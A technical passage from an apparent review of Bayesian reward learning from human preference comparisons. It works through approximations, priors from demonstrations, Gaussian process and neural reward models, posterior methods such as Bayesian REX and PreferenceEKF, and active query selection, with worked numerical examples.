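Weights that agree with the answer keep their full density, and weights that disagree lose density exponentially. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses the same replacement. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık's doctoral thesis, explains that it makes adaptive Metropolis efficient. The replacement always reaches its maximum, 1, at $w = 0$, so the sampler can start there without first searching for the peak. Log-concavity is not the advantage, since the exact likelihood is already log-concave.

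In the merging example from the first section, where the feature difference is $(2, -1)$, the exact likelihoods were 0.881 for a passenger who wants only speed and 0.269 for one who wants only clearance. The replacement gives 1 and $e^{-1} = 0.368$, which lowers the posterior probability of the speed hypothesis from 0.766 to 0.731.

That is a small change, but the replacement has a larger effect on hypotheses about how strongly the passenger feels. It equals the exact likelihood times $1 + \exp(-\lvert w \cdot \psi \rvert)$, so it favours weights under which the two clips are nearly tied, by up to a factor of two per answer. For example, one hypothesis is that the passenger cares about nothing, $w = 0$, and answers at random. If the passenger picks the faster merge ten times in a row, the exact model gives the speed hypothesis about 290 times the likelihood of this one. The replacement gives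 both a likelihood of 1, however many times the passenger picks the faster merge.

The replacement also makes the MAP estimate unreliable. With a uniform prior, every weight vector that agrees with all the answers ties with $w = 0$ for the highest density. If the passenger makes enough mistakes that no other vector agrees with every answer, $w = 0$ is the only peak, and the MAP estimate describes a passenger with no preferences. Sadigh and colleagues generated their car's behaviour from the mean of the distribution, which still points in a useful direction. The exact likelihood is the better choice for a MAP estimate.

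### Demonstrations as the prior

A uniform prior treats a passenger who enjoys collisions as no less plausible than one who avoids them, so the learner spends its early queries ruling out absurd rewards. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, get a better prior from demonstrations. In their method, DemPref, the person first controls the robot to produce one or more trajectories $\tau^D$. The learner assumes that the person is more likely to show trajectories with higher returns:

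$$P(\tau^D \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D\, w \cdot \Phi(\tau^D)\right).$$

Here $\beta_D$ measures how well the person demonstrates. The demonstrations turn the uniform prior into

$$p_0(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_{j} \Phi(\tau^D_j)\Big), \qquad \lVert w \rVert \le 1,$$

and comparisons then update $p_0$ in the usual way. The logarithm of $p_0$ is linear in $w$, so the posterior remains log-concave. Bıyık and colleagues, who developed DemPref further in 2021, set $\beta_D = 0.02$ by default. At that value, one demonstration makes $w$ only $e$ times as probable as $w'$ when its return under $w$ is 50 units higher, so the prior leaves the comparisons plenty of room to overrule it.

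The formula for $p_0$ in both papers omits a normalising sum that depends on $w$. Probabilities over trajectories must add up to one, so the likelihood of a demonstration should be $\exp(\beta_D R_w(\tau^D))$ divided by the sum of the same expression over every trajectory the person could have shown. Suppose a car can travel at only 20 or 30 metres per second, speed is the only feature, and the person demonstrates 20. With $\beta_D = 1$, the shortened formula gives $\exp(20w)$, which rises with $w$, so the learner would conclude that the person likes speed. The full likelihood is $1/(1 + \exp(10w))$, which correctly falls with $w$. Measuring speed relative to the average of 25 fixes this example, so engineers who use the shortened formula should at least centre their features.

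Palan and colleagues tested the prior in three simulated tasks: motorway driving, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a goal with a robot arm. They chose a true weight vector for each task and generated demonstrations by optimising the corresponding reward. They measured success by the average cosine of the angle between sampled weights and the true weights, which is 0 for a uniform prior and 1 for perfect knowledge. Over eight runs per condition, one demonstration and 10 queries did as well as 30 queries without a demonstration in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching.

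Extra demonstrations helped less reliably. Three demonstrations beat one in the landing task and early in the driving task, but did worse than one in the reaching task. Palan and colleagues attribute the worse result to poorer demonstrations, which concentrate the prior further from the truth. The missing sum may also contribute, since each additional demonstration repeats the same error.

DemPref can also include the demonstration in its queries. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next query. Palan and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model for these responses, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best of three, then the better of the remaining two. Ranking three trajectories taught the learner as much as picking the best of five. Retaining the demonstration helped most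 when it was poor. In the landing task, 10 queries with the demonstration retained matched about 20 without it if the demonstration was poor, and about 15 if it was good.

Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. They argue that a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but that the learner can choose better queries after seeing one. *APReL* describes starting with demonstrations as proven optimal. The argument works for a single query. The theorem also covers a series of queries, but there the proof assumes that choosing the best next query each time produces the best series, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that their selection rule has no such guarantee. Starting with demonstrations is still sensible advice.

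### Dropping linearity

If return is linear in speed, faster is always better or always worse, so no weight can represent a preference for 65 miles per hour over both 50 and 80. An engineer can add a feature for the squared distance from an ideal speed, as Sadigh and colleagues did with the speed limit, but has to know the ideal speed in advance.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, keep the features and let the reward be almost any smooth function of them, $R(\tau) = f(\Phi(\tau))$. Their prior over $f$ is a Gaussian process: for any finite set of trajectories, the rewards have a joint Gaussian distribution. The mean is zero, and a function called a kernel gives the covariance between two rewards. Apart from a correction explained below, theirs is

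$$k(\tau_i, \tau_j) = \exp\left(-\theta \lVert \Phi(\tau_i) - \Phi(\tau_j) \rVert^2\right).$$

With $\theta = 1$, two trajectories whose features are 0.5 apart have rewards with a correlation of 0.78, so an answer about one is also strong evidence about the other. At a distance of 2, the correlation is only 0.02. The linear model with a Gaussian prior is also a Gaussian process, with a kernel proportional to $\Phi(\tau_i) \cdot \Phi(\tau_j)$. The two models differ most for trajectories unlike any the person has seen. There, the linear estimate keeps rising or falling in a straight line, while the smooth kernel's estimate returns to zero with high uncertainty. Because the smooth kernel uses straight-line distance between features, changing the units of one feature changes the results, a weakness it shares with Wilson and colleagues' method.

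For the response model, Bıyık and colleagues use a normal curve instead of the logistic one:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid f) = F\left(\frac{f(\Phi(\tau_1)) - f(\Phi(\tau_2))}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $F$ is the normal curve from the target-policy model. The person now compares rewards instead of distances from a policy.

### The Laplace approximation

If people could give each trajectory a numerical score with Gaussian noise, the posterior would also be a Gaussian process, with simple formulas for its mean and covariance. A comparison instead multiplies the Gaussian prior by an S-shaped likelihood. The product is skewed, and after several comparisons its averages no longer have a convenient closed form.

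The Laplace approximation replaces the awkward posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. It works because the log of a Gaussian is a quadratic function. At the peak of the log posterior the slope is zero, so the best quadratic approximation contains only the height and the curvature. The learner needs two steps. It finds the rewards $\hat{f}$ of the queried trajectories that maximise

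$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log F\left(\frac{f_i^{(1)} - f_i^{(2)}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) - \frac{1}{2} f^\top K^{-1} f,$$

where $f_i^{(1)}$ and $f_i^{(2)}$ are the rewards of the two clips in query $i$ and $K$ is the matrix of prior covariances. Then it computes the covariance $(K^{-1} + W)^{-1}$, where $W$ contains the second derivatives of the log-likelihood with their signs reversed. Each informative answer adds to $W$ and so narrows the posterior. For a new trajectory, the predicted reward is $k_*^\top K^{-1} \hat{f}$, where $k_*$ lists its prior covariances with the queried trajectories.

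A single comparison shows how accurate the approximation is. Let $g$ be the difference between two rewards, with a standard normal prior, and set $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$. After the person prefers the first trajectory, the posterior of $g$ is proportional to $\exp(-g^2/2)\,F(g)$.

| | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $g$ | 0.564 | 0.506 |
| Standard deviation of $g$ | 0.826 | 0.813 |
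| Probability that the first trajectory is better | 0.750 | 0.733 |

The Laplace approximation puts the posterior mean at the peak, so the mean equals the MAP estimate. The exact posterior has a longer tail on the right, and the approximation removes any difference between that posterior's mean and its peak. Expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian to each answer's contribution in turn, is more accurate but slower, and Bıyık and colleagues chose Laplace for speed.

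### Linear and Gaussian process models compared

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two models on a simulated driving task with four features and a task with two features in which a robot hits a falling capsule into a basket. They drew the true reward at random, as either a linear function or a degree-two polynomial, and simulated answers with the noise their response model assumes. Each learner chose up to 200 informative queries. They then tested how well each learner predicted error-free answers about new trajectories, and repeated each experiment five times. They filtered the test trajectories to keep them varied, because the car barely moves in most random driving trajectories.

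When the true reward was polynomial, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than the linear model, whose accuracy varied widely between runs depending on how close to linear the true function was. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) added a swimming robot with ten features taken directly from its states and actions. With a linear true reward on this robot, the Gaussian process was still behind after 200 queries, though improving. They attribute this to the number of features, and found that runs beyond 200 queries required too much computation.

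An engineer could also have added the squares and products of the features to the linear model, which would let it represent a polynomial of degree two with only 14 weights in the driving task. The simulations did not test this model, so they are stronger evidence against a linear reward with the wrong features than for the need for Gaussian processes. The advantage of Gaussian processes is that nobody has to guess the shape of the reward beforehand. In the 2020 paper's mini-golf study, ten people could have favourite targets in the middle of the robot's range. After 15 queries, the Gaussian process predicted 74 per cent of their held-out answers, and the linear model predicted 62 per cent.

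### What comparisons leave undetermined

Some features of a reward function stay unknown however many questions the person answers. For example, comparing equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal it, because one extra unit per step adds ten more units to a 40-step clip than to a 30-step clip. The constant doesn't affect the best policy if every journey lasts equally long, but it matters when the car's behaviour can end the journey. With a large enough penalty per step, crashing at once might give the highest return.

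In the Gaussian process model, Bıyık and colleagues remove the ambiguity by setting the reward to zero at an arbitrary point $\bar{\Phi}$. They subtract $\exp(-\theta \lVert \Phi(\tau_i) - \bar{\Phi} \rVert^2 - \theta \lVert \Phi(\tau_j) - \bar{\Phi} \rVert^2)$ from the kernel, which makes the prior variance zero at that point. This loses no generality, because shifting a reward function by a constant to make it zero there doesn't change any preferences.

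The scale of the reward is also unknown when $\beta$ is unknown. An engineer can fix the length of $w$ at 1 and infer $\beta$, or fix $\beta$ and infer the length. The choice is a convention and doesn't change which trajectory scores highest. But the scale matters if the engineer adds another term to the learned reward, such as a penalty for fuel use.

The common rule $\lVert w \rVert \le 1$ limits how reliable a person's answers can be under the Bradley-Terry model. Biyik and colleagues justify the rule in their 2024 paper by pointing out that $w$ and $cw$ give the same true preferences for any positive $c$. But in this model, a longer weight vector also means fewer mistakes. If $\beta = 1$ and two clips differ by a feature vector of length 2, the rule limits the log-odds to 2, so the modelled probability of choosing the worse clip is at least 12 per cent. The learner cannot infer a lower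 error rate for these clips, however consistent the person's answers are. A larger $\beta$, or features in smaller units, raises the limit on the log-odds.

More dangerous gaps arise when the queries never separate two features. Suppose that in every query the faster merge is also the closer one, with feature differences always proportional to $(2, -1)$. A passenger with weights $(1, 0)$, who ignores clearance, gives the same answers as one with weights $(2, 2)$, who values it as much as speed, because adding any multiple of $(1, 2)$ to the weights changes nothing. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero and unlimited answers from either passenger, the MAP estimate and the posterior mean both approach $(0.8, -0.4)$, the shortest vector that fits the answers. This vector gives clearance a negative weight, so a car that followed it would steer towards other vehicles even when doing so gained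 no speed. The engineer could tell that the weight on clearance is a guess only from the spread of the posterior.

Comparisons of whole clips also cannot show when a reward is given if moving it from the start of an overtaking manoeuvre to the end leaves every clip's total the same. Such differences may never affect behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) therefore treats rewards as equivalent if they agree on a chosen measure, such as how they rank trajectories or how probable they make each answer. This is often a fairer test than the angle between weight vectors, which penalises errors that don't change the robot's behaviour.

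### Reusing the reward

An explicit reward function can still apply when conditions change after the person has expressed their preferences. If the passenger answered queries about a dry road and the road is now wet, the weights on speed and clearance may still be right. A planner or reinforcement learning algorithm has to compute a new policy, because the car must brake earlier, but the passenger need not answer the queries again. Wilson and colleagues' method skips the planning step, but the target policy it infers specifies an action for each state, so a policy inferred for the dry road may brake too late on the wet one.

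Reuse works only if the learner has inferred the relevant weights correctly. In the merging example, the wrongly inferred negative weight on clearance does no harm as long as speed and clearance always trade off in the same proportion, but it becomes hazardous on a road where they do not. Palan and colleagues saw a similar failure in a robot arm trained from demonstrations alone. The learner had put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, and when the obstacle was closer than in training, the arm often made no attempt to reach its goal.

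## Extending the posterior to neural networks

An engineer can describe a motorway merge with four features, but nobody can write such a list for a camera image or a video-game screen. For these inputs, researchers use a reward model, a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a reward. The network learns its own features, but Bayesian inference then requires a probability distribution over its thousands or even billions of weights.

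### The cost of a single proposal

A sampler has to compute the likelihood of every reward function it proposes. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, this takes a long time. The usual model assumes that a demonstrator favours actions that lead to high returns:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q^*_R(s,b))}.$$

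Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the highest expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, under the reward function $R$. To compute it, the learner has to find the best policy under $R$, then start again for the next proposed reward function. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

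Learning from comparisons avoids this step because the Bradley-Terry model requires only the returns of the trajectories in the queries. The learner computes each return by running the network on the stored states and adding up the predicted rewards, without a simulator or planning.

The preference likelihood takes less computation, but it provides less information per good trajectory. Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches in 100 random grid worlds small enough to solve exactly. They gave one learner optimal demonstrations and the other an equal number of random trajectories, ranked by true return. With two trajectories each, the demonstration learner's policy fell short of the best possible return by 0.044 and the preference learner's by 1.779, because two ranked trajectories give only one comparison. With ten each, the shortfalls were 0.020 and 0.019.

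When both learners had only optimal demonstrations, the preference learner had to create comparisons by ranking the demonstrations above random behaviour. With 30 demonstrations, its shortfall was 0.034, while the other learner's was 0.006. Comparisons evidently work best when the trajectories range from bad to good.

### Bayesian REX

Even without planning, sampling all the weights of a deep network is slow. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) proposed sampling only the last layer, and Brown and colleagues developed the idea into Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX). For each Atari game, they trained it on 12 recordings of mediocre play, ranked by game score, which gives 66 pairs.

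The first step is to train a network that compresses each screen into an embedding $\phi(s)$, a list of 64 numbers. Training on several tasks helps these numbers capture useful information. Small additional networks use the embeddings to predict which action the player took between two successive screens, what follows a given action, how many steps separate two screens, and which of two clips ranks higher. Another network reconstructs the original screen from its embedding.

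The learner then freezes the embedding and writes the reward as $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The return of a trajectory becomes

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w \cdot \phi(s) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s).$$

Since $\Phi_\tau$ does not depend on $w$, the learner computes it once for each trajectory and stores it. The problem is then the linear one from the previous section, with 64 learned features instead of four hand-written ones. The sampler takes a small random step from the current $w$, rescales the result to length 1, and accepts or rejects it in the usual way.

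Freezing the embedding reduces the computation needed to evaluate proposals. Let $m$ be the number of trajectories, $T$ their length, $N$ the number of proposals, $k$ the size of the embedding and $|R|$ the computation for one pass through the network. If every weight can change, each proposal requires a pass for each of the $mT$ states, for a total of $O(mTN|R|)$. With a frozen embedding, the learner makes those $mT$ passes only once. Each proposal then takes $m$ dot products of vectors of length $k$, for a total of $O(mT|R| + mkN)$.

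The Atari network's layer sizes imply roughly five million multiplications per pass. Suppose each of the 12 recordings lasts 1,000 steps and the sampler makes 100,000 proposals. If every proposal changed all the weights, sampling would take about $6 \times 10^{15}$ multiplications. With the frozen embedding, the initial passes take $6 \times 10^{10}$, and all the proposals together add only $8 \times 10^{7}$.

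Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. The five minutes do not include pre-training, which they ran on a separate machine. Successive samples are very similar, so they kept only every twentieth for their experiments. Even allowing for both points, this is far faster than ten hours for one sample. The posterior was good enough to train policies that played better than the best recording in all five games tested.

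The drawback is that the posterior contains no uncertainty about the features. If the embedding of a road scene doesn't encode the distance to the nearest car, no setting of $w$ can reward keeping clear of it. Every posterior sample then ignores that distance, and their agreement can be mistaken for confidence. Pre-training therefore matters a great deal. When Brown and colleagues left out the ranking task, the policies scored zero in the racing game Enduro. But including that task means that the same rankings are used twice, first to shape the features and then in the likelihood, which probably makes the posterior too narrow.

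The prior rules out any $w$ that gives the lowest-ranked recording a negative return. This excludes some reward functions altogether, although Brown and colleagues describe it as only a shift in the range of returns. A weighted sum of fixed features generally has no constant term that could be adjusted to shift the returns.

### A Gaussian over the last layer

Reward models for language models have a similar structure. A large network maps a prompt and an answer to a feature vector, and a final layer turns the vector into a score. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train such a model in the ordinary way and then apply the Laplace approximation to its last layer. They treat the trained weights as the MAP estimate, which is correct if training includes a penalty that corresponds to the prior.

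The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, with covariance $H^{-1}$. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, which has a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight,

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1 - p_i)\, \psi_i \psi_i^\top,$$

where $\psi_i$ is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the first answer. For a new pair with feature difference $\psi_*$, the variance of the predicted difference in reward is $\psi_*^\top H^{-1} \psi_*$. It is large when the pair differs in ways that earlier pairs did not.

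The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ gives most weight to near ties. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\psi_i$ has length 2, a comparison with $p_i = 0.5$ adds 1 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) along $\psi_i$, doubling it. A comparison with $p_i = 0.98$ adds only 0.08.

Restricting the calculation to the last layer makes it feasible. In the language-model experiment, the last layer has about 512 weights, so $H$ has about 260,000 entries. Cercola and colleagues trained about 6 million weights, and a matrix for all of them would have about 36 trillion entries. That matrix might also not define a valid Gaussian, because the loss of a deep network can curve downwards in some directions. This problem does not arise for the last layer alone, because the log posterior is concave when the features are fixed.

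They first tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem whose lowest point lies in a narrow curved valley. The learner was told only which of two points was better. They compared it with preferential Bayesian optimisation, which models the unknown function with a Gaussian process. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, and on the two-dimensional problem the Gaussian process method completed only about 850 comparisons in the ten hours allowed. The neural method's final error was 44 per cent lower on average. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural method completed all 4,000.

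The language-model results are less convincing. The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and the preferences came from another reward model, PairRM, instead of people. After 1,400 comparisons, the best version of the method predicted 59.7 per cent of held-out preferences, against 56.1 per cent for standard training, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent, but they came from a single run, in which standard training did worse than it had with less data.

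The method also used its posterior to choose which answers to compare, while the standard method compared randomly generated ones, so the experiment tests the two changes together. With 3,500 comparisons, the best of the five settings ignored uncertainty when choosing the second answer in each pair, so the Gaussian may have contributed little to the improvement. Cercola and colleagues did not test whether the better reward model led to a better language model.

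Like Bayesian REX, last-layer Laplace leaves the features fixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) places distributions over both the features of each answer and the last layer's weights.

### PreferenceEKF: filtering in a subspace

PreferenceEKF, the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, lets weights throughout the network vary, but only in a limited number of directions. It begins by training the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 small steps and recording the weights along the way. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the main directions in which the weights moved. With 200 directions as the columns of a matrix $A$, and $\theta_*$ as the weights at the end of this training, every network the learner considers has weights

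$$\theta = Az + \theta_*.$$

Only the 200 numbers in $z$ are unknown. For a 17-dimensional state, the networks in the main experiments have 5,377 weights. A covariance matrix for all of these weights would have 29 million entries, compared with 40,000 for $z$.

The learner keeps a Gaussian over $z$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter. A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is $z$ and the measurement is the person's answer, $y = 1$ if they preferred the first clip and $y = 0$ otherwise. The ordinary filter requires the measurement to depend linearly on the hidden quantity. The extended filter handles a nonlinear relationship by replacing it with its tangent at the current mean.

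The filter first computes $\hat{p}$, the probability that the network at $\mu$ gives to the first clip. It then computes how fast this probability changes with $z$:

$$g = \hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})\, \nabla_z \left[ R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2) \right].$$

The update is

$$K = \frac{\Sigma g}{g^\top \Sigma g + V}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y - \hat{p}), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{new}} = \Sigma - K g^\top \Sigma,$$

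where $V$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the answer. A surprising answer moves the mean a long way, especially in directions where the learner was uncertain. The filter repeats the calculation five times for each answer, with a tangent at the latest estimate, and then has no further use for that answer. To sample a whole network, the learner draws a $z$ from the Gaussian and computes $Az + \theta_*$.

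To see how good the approximation is, suppose that $z$ is a single number with mean 0 and variance 0.07, and that the difference in returns is $4z$. Then $\hat{p} = 0.5$ and $g = 1$. With the paper's setting of $V = 0.07$, an answer in favour of the first clip gives $K = 0.5$.

| After one answer | Mean of $z$ | Variance of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| One filter step, $V = 0.07$ | 0.250 | 0.035 |
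| Five repetitions, $V = 0.07$ | 0.231 | 0.042 |
| One filter step, $V = 0.25$ | 0.109 | 0.055 |

The filter moves about twice as far as it should and ends up too certain. The last row shows that the tangent does not cause this. A yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a tie, so a constant $V$ of 0.07 makes answers about close pairs look more reliable than the Bradley-Terry model implies. When the model is more than about 92 per cent sure of the answer, the same $V$ makes the answer look less reliable than the model implies. The paper reports that performance is sensitive to the noise settings. With a small $V$ and a wide prior, the fit to new comparisons improved for a few queries and then steadily got worse.

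### Tests on simulated robots

The main experiments used 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour that includes simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and maze navigation. After the eight initial comparisons, each learner made 60 queries about 50-step clips. A program answered them using the tasks' true rewards, and about 5 to 15 per cent of its answers were wrong. The score was the probability that the learner assigned to the answers in 3,000 test queries.

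PreferenceEKF had four baselines. The first was an ensemble of five separately trained networks. The second was dropout, which approximates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. The third was a Laplace approximation over the entire network, computed with the library *laplax* (2025). The fourth was MCMC over the last layer, which is closely related to Bayesian REX.

Over the 60 queries, PreferenceEKF fitted the test answers clearly better than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace. Its lead over last-layer MCMC was too small to distinguish from chance, but the paper describes it as over 40 times faster than that method and roughly 5 times faster than the ensemble. When the learners chose their own queries, PreferenceEKF's average run took 12 minutes, compared with 780 for last-layer MCMC and 355 for Laplace.

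Much of this advantage comes from processing each answer once, whereas the other methods reprocessed all the data after every query. When a second test limited them to a similar amount of computation per update, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn the preferences at all. Last-layer MCMC still learned them well but remained slower. PreferenceEKF also kept its lead when every method used only five sampled networks, so its usual 100 samples do not explain the result.

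The filter's predictions were also well calibrated: when it gave an answer a probability of 80 per cent, for example, that answer turned out right about 80 per cent of the time. It had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. How general this finding is remains unclear, because the paper attributes it to three runs on one walking task in one place and to all 12 tasks in another. The filter's overconfidence in the small example evidently did not ruin its predictions here, perhaps because the program's answers were fairly reliable.

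Policies trained on the recorded data with each method's average predicted reward were of similar quality for all five methods. They were as good as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The policies may be similar partly because offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings alone, largely copies the recorded behaviour when it all comes from an expert, whatever the reward. Even so, the case for PreferenceEKF rests on its speed and predictions, not on better policies.

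Larger networks require a partial return to frozen features. For tasks with camera images, the researchers started from an existing image-recognition network, adjusted it on 150 labelled comparisons, froze it, and ran the filter only on the small network that turned its output into a reward. The method then did about as well as an ensemble. The paper leaves open whether it would work for the largest reward models. Storage is one obstacle, because a matrix $A$ with 200 columns would have 1.4 trillion entries for a network with 7 billion weights. The columns can also be random directions, which a program could regenerate when needed instead of storing. Random directions worked as well as learned ones when there were enough of them, and they removed the need for initial comparisons.

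### Training a network to output the posterior

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. The learner picks a convenient family of distributions $q$ and adjusts its parameters to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\left[ \log p(D \mid R) \right] - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is higher for distributions that explain the answers, and the second penalises distance from the prior $p$. In amortised variational inference, a neural network outputs the parameters of $q$, so the learner can get a distribution for a new state without optimising again.

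*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of any state and action. It learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together, with a separate likelihood for each, and was tested only on simulated feedback. In small grid worlds, it took under 5 seconds, against about 155 for MCMC, and led to policies that were as good or better. MCMC was slower largely because the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops required it to solve a planning problem for every proposal, so a learner that uses only comparisons would gain less.

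The method draws each step's reward independently, which discards any correlation between the errors. Suppose a clip has 50 steps and the reward of each has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the return has a standard deviation of about 0.7. But if they all stem from one unknown, such as how much the passenger values speed, they add up, and the standard deviation is 5. Independent draws can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty in a trajectory's return.

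*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its reward model reads a few example comparisons along with the pair it has to judge, and adapts to the preferences in the examples without further training. It outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that the first answer is better. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2 per cent, so the benefit is adaptability more than accuracy. For instance, when the examples favoured harmful answers, the model favoured them too.

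The width of the Beta distribution is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues multiply the penalty term by a weight $\lambda$ that shrinks as the number of examples grows. With a uniform prior, the best distribution for a training pair has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that satisfy $\alpha + \beta = 2 + 1/\lambda$, and a larger sum means a narrower distribution. This formula holds even if people disagree about the pair, so the training objective ties the model's confidence to the number of examples, whether or not they agree. The penalty still reduced error in a test with 32 examples drawn from a mixture of opposing preferences, where it cut the gap between the model's choices and the mixture from 0.25 to 0.10.

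### Several explanations for the same answers

With fixed features and a Gaussian prior, the posterior over the last layer has one peak, but a posterior over a whole network usually has many. Some of these peaks are harmless duplicates, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the reward. Others correspond to different hypotheses about what the person wants.

Suppose again that in every query the faster merge is also the closer one. In the linear model, the weights that fit the answers form one long ridge, and a wide Gaussian can cover it. In a neural network, a reward for speed and a reward for closeness may sit at separate peaks of the posterior, with poorly fitting networks in between. A Laplace approximation or a Kalman filter approximates the posterior around one peak and gives almost no probability to the other. The learner can then be confident in the wrong reward,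 and the engineer can't detect this from its covariance matrix.

The problem remains when the features are frozen, because pre-training fixes one set of features before sampling begins. Separately trained networks can end up at different peaks of the posterior, which is a good reason to use an ensemble despite the extra computation, but five networks can easily miss a peak. Conflicting preferences among several people cause a similar difficulty, and PreferenceEKF and all four methods compared with it fitted crowd-sourced answers poorly.

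## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A two-way answer carries at most one bit, so twenty answers can at best single out one hypothesis among about a million ($2^{20}$). Most queries yield far less than one bit. If every plausible weight vector ranks two merges the same way, the learner gains almost nothing by asking, because it can already predict the answer. With a posterior, the learner can work out in advance how much each possible answer would change its beliefs. It can't do this with a MAP estimate alone, which leaves out the alternatives that are still plausible.

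Choosing queries in this way is called active learning, and the score used to rank the candidates is called an acquisition function. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable, so the methods below choose one query or one small batch at a time.

### Disagreement and belief change

Wilson and colleagues, whose hypotheses are policies, proposed two criteria. In query by disagreement, the learner draws a starting state and two policies, $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, from the posterior. It then uses the simulator to estimate how different their clips would be:

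$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_i \sim \theta_i,\ \tau_j \sim \theta_j}\left[ f(\tau_i, \tau_j) \right].$$

If $g$ exceeds a threshold $t$, the person sees one clip from each policy. Otherwise the learner tries another state, and after a set number of failures it uses the pair with the largest $g$. The threshold satisfies $\Phi(t/\sigma_r) = 0.95$, so $t = 1.645$ when $\sigma_r = 1$. If one clip matched the target exactly and the other lay at distance $t$, the person would choose correctly 95 per cent of the time.

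This rule avoids pairs that look alike, but a policy's own randomness can push $g$ over the threshold. Two runs of the earlier policy that picks between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 differ by 0.48 per step on average, or 4.8 over ten steps, so the rule would treat two copies of the same policy as disagreeing. On the 300-step bicycle clips, an average gap of 0.0055 per step is enough to exceed the threshold.

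The second criterion, expected belief change, scores a set of candidate queries and picks the best. The score of a query $Q$ is the expected distance between the posteriors before and after the answer:

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid Q, D) \int \left| p(\theta \mid D) - p(\theta \mid D, Q, y) \right| d\theta.$$

The same formula works for reward weights. In the merging example, with feature difference $(2, -1)$, the answer "first" raised the probability of $w_A = (1, 0)$ from 0.5 to 0.766 and lowered that of $w_B = (0, 1)$ by the same amount, a total change of 0.532. The answer "second" would lower the probability of $w_A$ from 0.5 to 0.140, a total change of 0.720. The two answers have probabilities 0.575 and 0.425, so the expected change is 0.612. For two identical merges, the expected change would be zero.

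In the mountain car task, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. Selection also helped greatly in cart-pole. In both tasks, random queries often showed clips that were hard to tell apart, and later queries tended to repeat earlier ones. Selection hardly helped in acrobot or the bicycle task, where random queries already worked well.

Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement in every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute. Both methods drew their policies from the posterior, while the random baseline drew its policies from the prior. Some of their improvement over the baseline may therefore come from showing better policies rather than from the selection criteria. A baseline of random pairs from the posterior would have separated the two effects.

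### Volume removal

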